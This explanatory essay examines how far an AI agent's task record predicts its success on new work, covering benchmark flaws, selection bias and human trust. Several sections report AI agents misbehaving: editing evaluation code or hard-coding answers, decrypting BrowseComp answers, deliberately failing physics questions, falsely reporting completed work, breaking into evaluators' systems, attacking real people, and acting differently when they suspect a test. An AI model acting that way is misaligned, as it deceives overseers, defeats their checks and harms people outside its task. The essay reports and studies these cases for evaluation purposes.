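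Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap. METR notes that OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined on that screen benchmark to such clicks. A failure like that is not evidence about a task the agent can do by typing commands. Inaccurate clicks might not explain the poor results on WebArena, though, where agents could read the structure of a web page as text. These horizons are also for models from early 2025, and later models may have closed some of the gap.

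The time a task takes people is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AIs, even within software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rose steadily with length elsewhere. Success at three-minute tasks is therefore better evidence about half-hour tasks than success at half-hour tasks is about five-hour ones, although task length increases tenfold in both cases.

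Other measures of size predict success even less well. METR found that a video's length barely predicts whether a model can answer questions about it. On freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to how much the client was paying. Anyone extrapolating from small jobs to large ones should first check that their measure of size is related to the agent's success.

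Tasks of the same length can also differ in how messy they are. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes the 16 features that METR's original paper counted as messiness. They include irreversible mistakes, limited resources that each attempt uses up, and no easy way to tell whether you have succeeded. Messiness lowered AIs' performance more than people's, although AIs were improving about as fast on messy tasks as on neat ones. A migration that has no tests and runs on the real database has at least two of these features, so the agent's successes at bug fixes would overstate its chances of completing the migration, even if both jobs took an engineer an hour.

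### Tasks that need judgement

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires. But models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

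In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A long horizon on checkable tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model can decide which work is worth doing.

The usual explanation is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success, which is much easier when a program can check the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks that are harder to verify may not have seen the same speed-up. It is still unclear how much gains on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks.

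This is a reason for the managers to divide work by how success would be judged, as well as by subject. People might use "database migrations" for both moving a customer's data into a new layout without losing any and choosing a layout that will still suit the customer in three years, but only the first is checkable. All 50 migrations in the invented record could be of that kind.

### Tasks that look the same

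Results can fail to carry over even between tasks that most people would treat as interchangeable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes the variations as changes to the wording, the objects or the layout.

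Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when a family of question variations counted as correct only if the model answered every variation correctly on every try, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. They got every family right at least some of the time, so they could answer every type of question in the set, but they failed occasionally on about one family in seven.

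The failures were scattered across families, so a model that answered one question correctly still had a small chance of getting its near-copy wrong. If the failures had all come from a few types of question that the models could never answer, they would have affected only 2–4% of families, and a manager could have learned to avoid those. Average accuracy still carried over well. The scattered errors don't matter to a team that can tolerate a 3% error rate, but they are a much bigger problem for one that needs the same job done correctly a thousand times.

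Two features of the test limit how far it applies to agents' records. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so error rates on easy questions in general should be lower. The questions also need a single answer rather than a series of actions. Still, 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less on those than on text questions. This fits METR's finding about screens, and it is a reason to be careful with a record of text-based work when the new task involves looking at something.

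Rabanser and colleagues found similar inconsistency in agents. They built agents from 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each agent five times on each of the 165 tasks in the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that had passed a check for errors. Where the developer allowed it, they turned off the randomness in how the models generated text.

Rabanser and colleagues scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. The score is 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if two differ from the other three. Average consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more from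 run to run.

Most of the agents did nearly as well when tools sometimes returned errors or when data arrived in a different format. But many did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and how much worse varied a lot between models. Two managers who give the same migration to the same agent may therefore get different results because they worded it differently. Nobody would normally record the wording as a feature of the task, so any comparison class or selection diagram would omit it.

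Each benchmark had only one scaffold, and we should expect other scaffolds to give different levels of consistency, given the results on scaffolds above.

### Can the agent tell when it has failed?

The imperfect carry-over of agents' records would matter less if agents could identify which of their results were wrong, because a manager could then review only the doubtful cases. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They then measured two things that are easy to confuse.

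Calibration is good if an agent that reports 70% confidence succeeds about 70% of the time. Discrimination is good if the agent reports more confidence in its successes than in its failures, and it is measured with the same AUC that Ge and colleagues used for predicted difficulty. An agent could have one without the other. The agent in the invented record succeeded at 35 of 50 migrations. If it had reported 70% confidence after each one, its calibration would have been perfect, but its reports would not have helped find the 15 failures.

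Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its failures from its successes, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones. An agent that reliably flags its mistakes in customer service therefore may not do so in open-ended research. A team should check this for each kind of work by comparing the agent's reported confidence with verified results.

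The agents gave their confidence only after finishing, so these results are about recognizing failure rather than predicting it. A manager could use such confidence reports to choose which completed migrations to review. But the reports come too late to help the manager decide whether to give an agent the migration in the unfamiliar project, unless the agent first works on a copy of the database.

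## How does the way a record was collected mislead?

Benchmark evaluators decide in advance which tasks every agent will attempt, but engineers on a software team decide task by task what to give an agent, and they tend to choose tasks they expect to go well. The team's record then covers only the tasks they delegated.

### The tasks people kept for themselves

Suppose a team has 100 tasks a month, half easy and half hard. The agent would succeed at 95% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. The engineers can usually tell which is which, so they delegate 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones to the agent.

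| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated | 45 | 5 | 89.5% |
| Kept back | 5 | 45 | 45.5%, if it had tried |
| All tasks | 50 | 50 | 67.5% |

Only the first row appears in the record. Its 89.5% success rate is a good prediction as long as the same engineers keep choosing tasks the same way. But a manager who sees it may conclude that the agent should do every task. That would double the number of tasks and raise failures about sixfold, from about five a month to more than 30. The better the engineers are at spotting hard tasks, the more the record overstates how well the agent would do on the tasks they don't give it.

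Selection can also bias a record downward. If engineers use the agent only when they are stuck, its record will understate how well it would do on ordinary work.

In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem. Their main example was bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only released defendants can miss their court date. Comparing defendants with similar files doesn't solve the problem, because judges also react to unrecorded things they see in court. A released defendant with a bad file may have made a good impression. Similarly, an engineer may see that the code is tangled and keep the task without recording why.

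Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some judges release many more people than others. They knew the outcomes of the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, and used them to work out how a stricter rule would have done if it had jailed some of those defendants.

A software team can make a related comparison if it assigns tasks to engineers by rota. Suppose one engineer delegates as in the table, while a bolder colleague delegates all the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones. Out of 100 tasks each, the cautious engineer delegates 50 and gets about 45 successes, and the bolder one delegates 90 and gets about 64. The 40 extra tasks produced about 19 extra successes, so the agent succeeds at about 47% of the tasks that only the bolder engineer would delegate. This calculation doesn't require a record of which tasks were hard, but it assumes that the bolder engineer would delegate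 everything the cautious one would, and that both direct the agent equally well. We have no results for the ten tasks that even the bolder engineer keeps, so we know only that the agent's success rate on the whole queue is between about 64% and 74%.

### When a causal graph allows a correction

We can add a node called "delegated" to a causal graph, with arrows from everything that affects the decision to hand a task over. Every task in the record was delegated, so they all have the same value at this node. In 2014 Elias Bareinboim, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl proved that we can recover the success rate for tasks with certain features from the record alone if and only if, given those features, success is independent of delegation in the graph.

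Suppose difficulty is the only thing that affects both delegation and success:

delegated ← difficulty → success

If the team has recorded difficulty, the delegated tasks give the correct success rates of 95% for easy tasks and 40% for hard ones. The team can then use the transport formula to weight these rates by the shares of easy and hard tasks in its whole queue, which are half each, to get 67.5%. If the engineers know how hard the tasks were but never recorded it, the path stays open and the team cannot close it using the record.

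Selection can also distort comparisons within the record. Suppose engineers delegate a migration only if the project has tests or the code looks simple. Because the record contains only delegated tasks, every recorded migration without tests then involves code that looked simple. This could be true of the eight migrations without tests in the invented record of 200 tasks. The agent's 50% would then be its success rate on simple-looking migrations, and the migration in the unfamiliar project might be one the engineers would previously have done themselves. If so, a manager who narrowed the class to migrations without tests would still overestimate the agent's chance of success.

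The worst case is when a run's success affects whether it is recorded, because adjusting for other features can't remove the resulting bias. This happens if engineers delete some failed runs, or log a task only once someone has merged the agent's change. Suppose they log every success but only half of the failures. A kind of task with a true success rate of 50% will then appear to have a rate of 67%, and one with a true rate of 80% will appear to have a rate of 89%. The odds of success double in both cases, so the record still correctly shows that the odds are four times as high for the second kind as for the first. But it doesn't give the true success rate for either, which someone needs in order to check whether the agent meets their threshold for trust.

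### Letting chance choose a few tasks

A team can avoid most of this by handing over some tasks at random. Suppose it randomly picks 40 of the tasks its engineers would have kept and lets the agent try them. The agent should succeed at about 18, which gives a 95% range of roughly 30–60% for its success rate. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the 89.5% doesn't apply to these tasks. Random selection works even if the engineers can't explain why they hesitated, because their hesitation no longer determines which tasks the agent receives. About 22 of the 40 attempts will fail, so the team should supervise them or run them on copies.

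People can undermine a random draw. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that compare people with and without access to AI, but several of its warnings apply here too. Participants may not follow the instructions, and developers may update the model halfway through. An engineer who thinks a randomly drawn task is hopeless might quietly repair the agent's work or take the task back, which would reintroduce the selection that the random draw was meant to remove. The guidelines recommend monitoring compliance and keeping the same model version throughout the study. Even a perfect draw represents only the queue it came from, and it doesn't correct mistakes in judging which attempts succeeded.

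### Failures marked as successes, and successes as failures

If a share *u* of an agent's failures goes unnoticed, an agent with a true success rate *p* will have a recorded rate of

r = p + u(1 − p), so p = (r − u)/(1 − u)

The recorded success rate for migrations without tests is 50%. If a quarter of failures went unnoticed, the true rate is about 33%. If half did, the true rate is zero, because every recorded success was an unnoticed failure. We should expect unnoticed failures most in projects without tests, because no automatic check would catch a migration that drops a few rows, and the loss could go unseen until someone needs the missing data. The record may therefore understate how much worse the agent does without tests.

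Passing tests doesn't guarantee success either. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), a study of an agent that moves databases from one system to another, cites earlier work showing that limited test suites can overstate how much generated code is correct. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would refuse to merge half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests. Some of those solutions may work but be badly written.

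Scoring errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in one set of software tasks that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and an overly strict check in another benchmark that understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%. Benchmarks also often count a refusal as a failure, although a refusal is little evidence of whether the agent could have done the work.

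### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after people had screened its 500 software problems for quality. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explained why the company had stopped using them. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems. The most common flaw, in 35.5%, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution and so rejected other working solutions.

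The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI audited only 138 that a model had trouble with. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty, and the other 362 problems could add to that. Auditing problems that a model fails is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong work, because a model tends to pass those.

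OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which is known as contamination. If an agent has seen a fifth of the tasks and solves all of those but only 60% of the rest, its recorded success rate will be 68%. For a company's private code, the better estimate is 60%.

Contamination can also help an agent pass a faulty test. For example, a test may accept a solution only if a new function has a certain name that the problem description never mentions. An agent that remembers the original solution will pass, but one that works out the solution for itself will probably fail. As agents get better at solving problems without relying on memory, faulty problems make up a larger share of those still unsolved, and gains on those faulty problems may reflect memory more than skill.

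OpenAI had recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. A team could do something similar with its own record by rechecking random samples of successes and failures and using the errors it finds to correct both rates.

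### Passing the test without doing the task

Agents can also pass a test by finding its answers online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, have leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model can come across them. In some cases, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Kirgis and colleagues also list agents that returned hard-coded solutions or edited the evaluation code to make it report success.

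Evaluators look for this behaviour with automated monitors, which miss some of it, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds. AISI describes a cybersecurity task that a setup error had made impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A team could catch some false successes by deliberately including a few impossible tasks, since any recorded success on those must be a marking error or a cheat.

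### Tuning an agent on the tasks it will be judged by

Even honest success is weak evidence if someone adjusted the agent until it succeeded at those particular tasks. Suppose a team tries ten versions of an agent's instructions on the same 20 tasks, and every version has a true success rate of 60%. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 76% on average. If the team keeps that version and reports its score, the record will be about 16 points too high, even though every task was marked correctly. Deliberately adjusting the agent to fit the 20 tasks can widen the gap.

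*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in coding agents that build or improve other agents. Each coding agent received a written requirement and some visible examples that it could use to test its work along the way. The researchers then froze the finished product and ran it on examples the coding agent had never seen. Eleven attempts to build an agent from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

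That comparison exaggerates the effect of tuning. Each task had only two visible examples, and the researchers designed the hidden ones to cover parts of the requirement that the visible ones left out. They also chose those eleven attempts for their high visible scores, some of which must have been lucky. A customer would still care about the 9.9, because the requirement described everything the hidden examples tested.

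A different part of the study gives cleaner evidence. In five tasks, coding agents tried to improve an existing agent's score on a benchmark, with visible and hidden examples drawn from the same pool. The improved versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible examples but only 1.8 on the hidden ones, so about six-sevenths of the gain did not carry over. Some of that gap is due to luck, because the researchers kept whichever version scored highest on the visible examples. But coding agents also deliberately fitted their code to the visible examples. On one benchmark, two of them wrote rules that recognized the visible types of task by keyword and followed a prepared plan for each. Their versions gained 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible examples and lost about 15 points each on the hidden ones.

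Visible examples did help the coding agents. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples on two of the tasks, going from none to two raised the hidden score by about 30 points. Four were no better than two, though that result is uncertain because each condition had only three attempts. A team therefore has good reason to tune its agent on old migrations, but it needs other migrations that played no part in the tuning to estimate how well the agent will do. If someone changes the instructions because of a failure on those reserved migrations, they too become visible examples and can no longer be used for the estimate.

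The study also gives two reasons to grade tasks by running the finished work rather than by easier substitutes. When a language model reviewed the code without running it, products that scored zero on the hidden examples got nearly the same rating as those that scored above zero (44.2 against 45.8, excluding the weakest model). In nine of 61 final reports, the coding agent claimed its work was complete when its own records contradicted this. The records contradicted none of the reports in which an agent admitted partial failure, so an agent's admission of failure may deserve more trust than its claim of success. The coding agents used models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI and others have since released stronger ones, for which the gap between these substitutes and actual results might be smaller.

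### Agents that can tell a test from real use

A team might run an agent on test projects and use the results to predict how it will behave at work. If the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, those results describe its behaviour under suspicion. Let *a* be how often it cheats when it suspects a test, and *b* how often it cheats when it doesn't. Suppose it suspects a test in a share *t* of tests and a share *v* of real tasks. If nothing else differs between the two settings,

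cheating in use − cheating in tests = (t − v)(b − a)

The gap is zero if the agent is equally suspicious in both settings or if suspicion doesn't change what it does. So we need to know how much suspicion changes the agent's behavior, as well as how often it suspects a test.

Recent figures for how often models suspect they are being tested are high. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. Anthropic's own figure for the same model, 43%, is narrower. It is the share of audit transcripts in which signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, as cheema explains in *Anthropic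 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the effect on behaviour was, or even of its direction.

A small experiment illustrates how much that can vary between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an added line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If both models suspected a test in 96% of tests and 10% of real tasks, Fable 5.2 would cheat in about 8% of tests and 31% of real tasks, while the gap for Fable 5.1 would be only about 3 points. The 10% is invented, and peralice calls the experiment's results very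 tentative.

Tests can make models look better or worse than they are in real work. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluator Apollo Research, reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they increased it. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite gap at OpenAI. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests.

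Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that a model's results depend on what it thinks the test is for. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line said that the benchmark measured behaviour and so hinted at its purpose. An agent that wrongly believes a test is about speed might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

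Most of this evidence is about safety. An agent has less obvious reason to act differently on ordinary tasks like migrations, but it still could. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

When an agent suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence than its bad behaviour. The good behaviour may disappear in real work, but the bad behaviour is harder to dismiss because an agent can also mistake real work for a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets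 were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

One remedy is to make tests resemble real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that uses real conversations, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a new model would behave in deployment. In the formula, this brings *t* closer to *v*, so the gap shrinks even if nobody knows how suspicion affects the agent. If the managers ran their agent on a copy of the unfamiliar project, placeholder customers and an empty error log might make the copy look like a test. A full copy of the real database, with personal details replaced by realistic ones, would give the agent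 less reason to suspect one.

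## How do people carry trust from one task to another?

A manager with an accurate record of an agent's work still has to decide which past successes are evidence about a new task, and most people do this without a formula. Someone who has watched an agent fix bugs all week will have an opinion about how it would handle a migration. Researchers have measured how people form such opinions, though mostly with chatbots and scripted assistants rather than agents.

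### One assistant, three kinds of task

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 American adults work with the same AI assistant on three kinds of task: finding grammatical errors in sentences, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right on 30% of the grammar tasks, 60% of the travel tasks and 90% of the picture questions. Each participant did ten tasks of each kind, and the order of the kinds varied between participants.

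For each task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, and earned a bonus for good performance. Whatever they chose, they then saw both the correct answer and the assistant's. Before each set of ten tasks and after every task, they estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right and rated their confidence in their own ability.

Participants who finished one kind of task with a 10-point higher estimate of the assistant started the next kind with an estimate about 3 points higher. This could mean trust carried over, or only that some people give every AI high ratings. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, the 3-point difference shrank to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. But that comparison can hide real carry-over, because someone who starts the second kind of task with an unusually high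 estimate will tend to finish it high too, and then return to their usual level for the third.

The varied order gives cleaner evidence, because a participant's general attitude to AI did not affect which kind of task came first. Some trust did carry over. Each 10 points of actual accuracy on the previous kind of task raised the next starting estimate by about 0.9 points. The AI was 60 points more accurate on the picture questions than on the grammar tasks, but coming from the picture questions rather than the grammar tasks raised the next starting estimate by only about 5 points.

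Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, since the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, because someone who doesn't know whether a system's success rates are correlated across tasks should let each inform the others a little, as in partial pooling. Carrying trust over happened to mislead people in this experiment because the better the system did on the first kind of task, the worse it always did on average on the other two, which participants had no way to know. The other two kinds averaged 45% accuracy when the picture questions came first and 75% when the grammar tasks did.

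Within each kind of task, people updated their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied (52%, or 47–49% under looser rules for which answers to include). To calculate how far they should move, the researchers asked them in advance what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. For example, if someone starts at 70% and says they would move to 73% or 63%, their answers fit a Beta distribution worth nine past tasks, and Bayes' rule then determines how far each later result should move them. Noise in these hypothetical answers may explain some of the shortfall, because it would make people look less responsive than they are.

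### From belief to delegation

Participants delegated more when they thought better of the assistant or less of themselves. With the other rating held constant, a 10-point higher estimate of the assistant raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and 10 points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. A 21% increase in the odds would move someone from a 50% chance of delegating to about 55%. Before the first task of each kind, self-confidence had no clear effect.

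When participants rated the assistant equally on both tasks, the odds of delegating a picture question were about three times the odds of delegating a grammar task, perhaps because people were less sure they could answer the picture question themselves. They were choosing between answering themselves and delegating, so it made sense to compare the assistant with themselves. But a manager's doubts about their own skill at migrations are no reason to require less trust in an agent before letting it work unsupervised.

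Participants also began with different expectations. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting estimate about 8 points higher. Participants who knew more about AI also gave higher starting estimates.

### Which answers change people's minds

Researchers studied how people carry trust from one task to another with robots before they studied it with language models. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied how people's trust changed as a robot did household tasks and as a simulated car drove and parked itself. They treated trust as a function that assigns a level to each task, instead of one level for the whole robot. Their models represented tasks by numbers fitted from data, so a result on one task could change trust on other tasks. These models predicted people's trust on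 unseen tasks better than the leading earlier models did.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, study how people who have seen a language model answer one question judge whether it will answer another correctly. They call this the human generalization function. They surveyed people and collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 sets covering subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the first answer didn't change people's estimate for the second. The changes that did occur followed a pattern. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, predicted which pairs would change people's minds with an AUC of 0.81, and it predicted more changes after wrong answers than after right ones.

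Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can do worse when people choose which tasks to give it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. After seeing the second model solve multivariable calculus problems, the same user gives it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, it gets only two-thirds of them right.

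They then tested eight real models and scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. They also scored the models with a wrong answer counting 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for someone who needs 99% confidence. GPT-4 then had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

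This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the gap is small and the expectations came from BERT's predictions rather than from people who had used each model. At the weighting for a 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely the average chance of failure that people would assign to questions the model gets wrong, which was below 40% for all eight models. The score doesn't apply the threshold to anyone's decision, and someone who required 99% confidence would rarely have used any of the models on those questions. Still, the result suggests that people are no better at anticipating a strong model's mistakes than a weak one's.

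### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people assume an AI finds hard what humans find hard. They build on item response theory. The perceived difficulty of a task for the AI is

λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

where λ runs from 0, for someone who ignores human difficulty, to 1, for someone who relies on it completely.

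In an invented example, a manager thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent would succeed at 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak one at 80% and 10%. The manager therefore starts with an estimate of 89% for an easy task and 35% for a hard one. If the agent then succeeds at a hard task, it is 86% likely to be strong, and the estimate for easy tasks rises to 95%. If it instead fails at an easy task, it is only 9% likely to be strong, and the estimate for hard tasks falls to about 15%. A success at an easy task would raise the estimate for hard tasks only slightly, from 35% to about 38%.

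This reasoning is sound for a person, because people who can do hard tasks can usually do easier ones of the same kind. It treats success on a hard task as evidence about every easier task. If different tasks are hard for the agent than for people, that inference is wrong, and the manager will trust the agent too much on some tasks and too little on others. The user in the calculus example makes the same mistake.

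To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. The chatbot answered 82% correctly, and its success was unrelated to how many people failed a problem. But participants predicted that it would solve about 90% of the problems that people found easiest and 65% of the hardest. As the theory predicts, they also raised their estimates more after seeing it solve a problem that people found hard. Based on the fitted relationship, seeing it solve a problem that 87% of people failed raised their estimate for another problem about 13 points more than seeing it solve one that 7% failed.

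The same habit can make people give up on a useful system. In a field experiment, 905 parents or parents-to-be saw a parenting chatbot give three useful answers and then two useless ones. Some saw understandable mistakes, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy, while others saw strange ones, such as recommending baby food. The strange mistakes lowered estimates of the chatbot's accuracy 80% more than the understandable ones did. Of the parents who saw strange mistakes, 39% then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

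### When human difficulty is a fair guide

Whether this habit misleads people depends on the task. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly while GPT-4o often got it wrong. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models agreed more with one another about which questions are difficult, but not with students' actual results.

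Other results, however, suggest that how hard people find a task is some guide to how hard AI will find it. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports this similarity for dilemmas about moderating online content. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), eight systems answered questions about the EU's AI Act, and their answers tended to be worse on questions that a human annotator had rated harder. METR's results on software tasks also suggest this pattern, although human difficulty is a poor guide when moving from coding tasks to tasks that involve operating software through a screen.

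Dreyfuss and Raux don't call the habit a bias. They point out that a new user knows little about an AI and would take longer to learn about each kind of task separately. For a manager with no record of an agent doing migrations, how hard the task is for people is a reasonable first guess, as long as results can replace it.

The studies also seem to disagree about how far trust spreads. Vafa and colleagues found that, for most pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change what people expected on the other, while Biswas and colleagues found that trust carried over between grammar and travel planning. Both could be right, because people in the first study saw one answer from an unnamed model, while those in the second had much more evidence: ten results from an assistant they had been using. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see some abilities as more closely related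 than others, so a model's answer about mathematics changes their view of its ability in physics but not in literature.

### How close this is to working with agents

Most of these participants were online survey-takers working on short questions. Two of the studies used AI models from 2024 or earlier, and the newest used a script as its AI. Biswas and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after every task, whereas a team may not discover a faulty migration for months. People who learn slowly from immediate feedback will probably learn even more slowly without it.

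Newer studies include more experienced users but have not yet observed their decisions with working agents. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), frequent users of agents read descriptions of failures and rated how each would affect what they delegated next. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) also used hypothetical situations, and warns that preferences may change once people encounter real errors. Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalizations to change as they gained experience with language models, and a software team that uses one agent every day has had far more chance to learn its odd weaknesses than anyone in these experiments.

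### Does a breakdown by task type help?

Biswas and colleagues recommend showing people how reliable an AI is at each kind of task, but they didn't test this. The nearest test is another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which 117 participants assigned 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. Colours and labels marked 30 problems as grade-school level and 30 as high-school level. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the high-school problems.

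At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each type. When the AI had a name and was presented as human-like, 55% chose the best policy and 34% gave the AI every problem. When the researchers presented it as a black box, 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave the AI every problem. Many people who saw results labelled by type still didn't use them well, but making the AI seem less human helped.

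Some of those mistakes may have been bad luck rather than bad reasoning. Someone who split the 30 easy problems evenly would be trying to detect a 12-point difference with a standard error of about 16 points. Giving the AI everything also reduced expected successes only slightly, from 14.4 out of 20 to about 13.2. Every participant saw the labels, so the experiment can't show whether labels are better than an overall success rate.

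Other ways of informing people have had weak effects. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, reports mixed results and lists displays of an AI's uncertainty among the methods that had no effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual puzzles recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors when they saw its predicted probabilities and 16.2% when they saw written explanations, but the differences between the types of support were not statistically significant. Both kinds of help concern single answers, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of a table of success rates by task type.

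Even if a manager reads such a table correctly, someone else may decide what to delegate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) considers workers who save themselves effort by delegating to AI while their organization bears the consequences of errors. They delegate some tasks that the organization would rather they did themselves, and for the same benchmark score they do so more often when the AI's performance is more uneven. A table would not change the workers' incentive to save effort by delegating.

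None of these studies compared people who saw an agent's record broken down by type of task with people who saw only the total, although the experiment would be simple. One group of engineers would see that an agent had succeeded at 182 of 200 tasks, and another would see the same record split into bug fixes, migrations with tests and migrations without tests. Both groups would then decide which new tasks to give the agent, and the researchers would run it on all the new tasks, including those the engineers kept for themselves.

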